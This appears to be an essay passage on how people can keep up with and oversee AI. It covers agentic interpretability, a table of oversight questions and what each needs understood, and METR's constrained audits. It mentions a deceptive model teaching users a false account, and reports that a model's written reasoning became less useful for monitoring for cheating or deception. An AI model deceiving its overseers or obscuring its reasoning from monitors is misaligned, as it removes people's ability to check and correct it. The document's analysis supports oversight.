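People can understand a model's proof without knowing how the model will behave. Most research on that question involves inspecting a model from outside or examining its internal workings. Kim and colleagues propose adding what they call agentic interpretability, in which the model actively teaches people about itself. It would keep track of what a user knows, offer explanations she hasn't asked for and adapt them as she learns. The researchers hope this will give people a better chance of "keeping up".

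Suppose a researcher asks a model how it judges answers, and its reply is that it favours flowery language. To check whether she has learned something true, an examiner shows her new answers and asks her to predict the model's ratings. This tests one part of comprehension, drawing conclusions about cases she hasn't seen.

Kim and colleagues offer a proposal but no experiment showing that it works, and they acknowledge several difficulties. Models often cannot explain why they behave as they do. A deceptive model could teach its user a false account, so they consider inspecting a model's workings better suited to high-stakes safety decisions. They suggest combining the two approaches by having researchers alter parts of a model while questioning it and look for contradictions. They also suggest using language models as stand-ins for human learners during development, which would be inexpensive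 but could not show that people had learned anything.

Overseers can also check the reasoning that many models write out before they answer for signs of cheating or deception. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its then-newest model's written reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes newer models, released in November, to which the finding may not apply. Still, the September finding is a reason to doubt that people can keep up with AI just by reading as well as they do now, because a better model's written reasoning may reveal less.

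### Which oversight needs comprehension

People can oversee some of what AI does without understanding how it works, but usually somebody has to understand something.

| Question | What people can rely on | What somebody has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Is this proof correct? | A proof checker | What the formal statement means |
| Does this program work? | Tests | Whether the tests cover the cases that matter |
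| Has a known fault become rarer? | Tests the model has not seen | Whether the tests resemble real use |
| Is a company's account of its AI accurate? | Independent auditors | The company's evidence |
| Will a model behave well when it could do serious harm? | Tests and monitoring, in part | Why the model behaves as it does |
| What should people use AI for? | Advice from people and models | The likely consequences |

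For the questions in the first three rows, people can leave most of the work to a computer, but they have to understand the standard it applies, which may change much more slowly than the AI does. The last two questions depend far more on comprehension because tests cannot settle them. For instance, people who cannot follow the consequences of a plan are in a poor position to say whether they want it.

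When auditors examine the evidence, most people don't have to understand it themselves, but they have to trust the auditors. METR's work at Anthropic shows how much trust this can require. METR saw confidential data and interviewed staff, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret the data. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.
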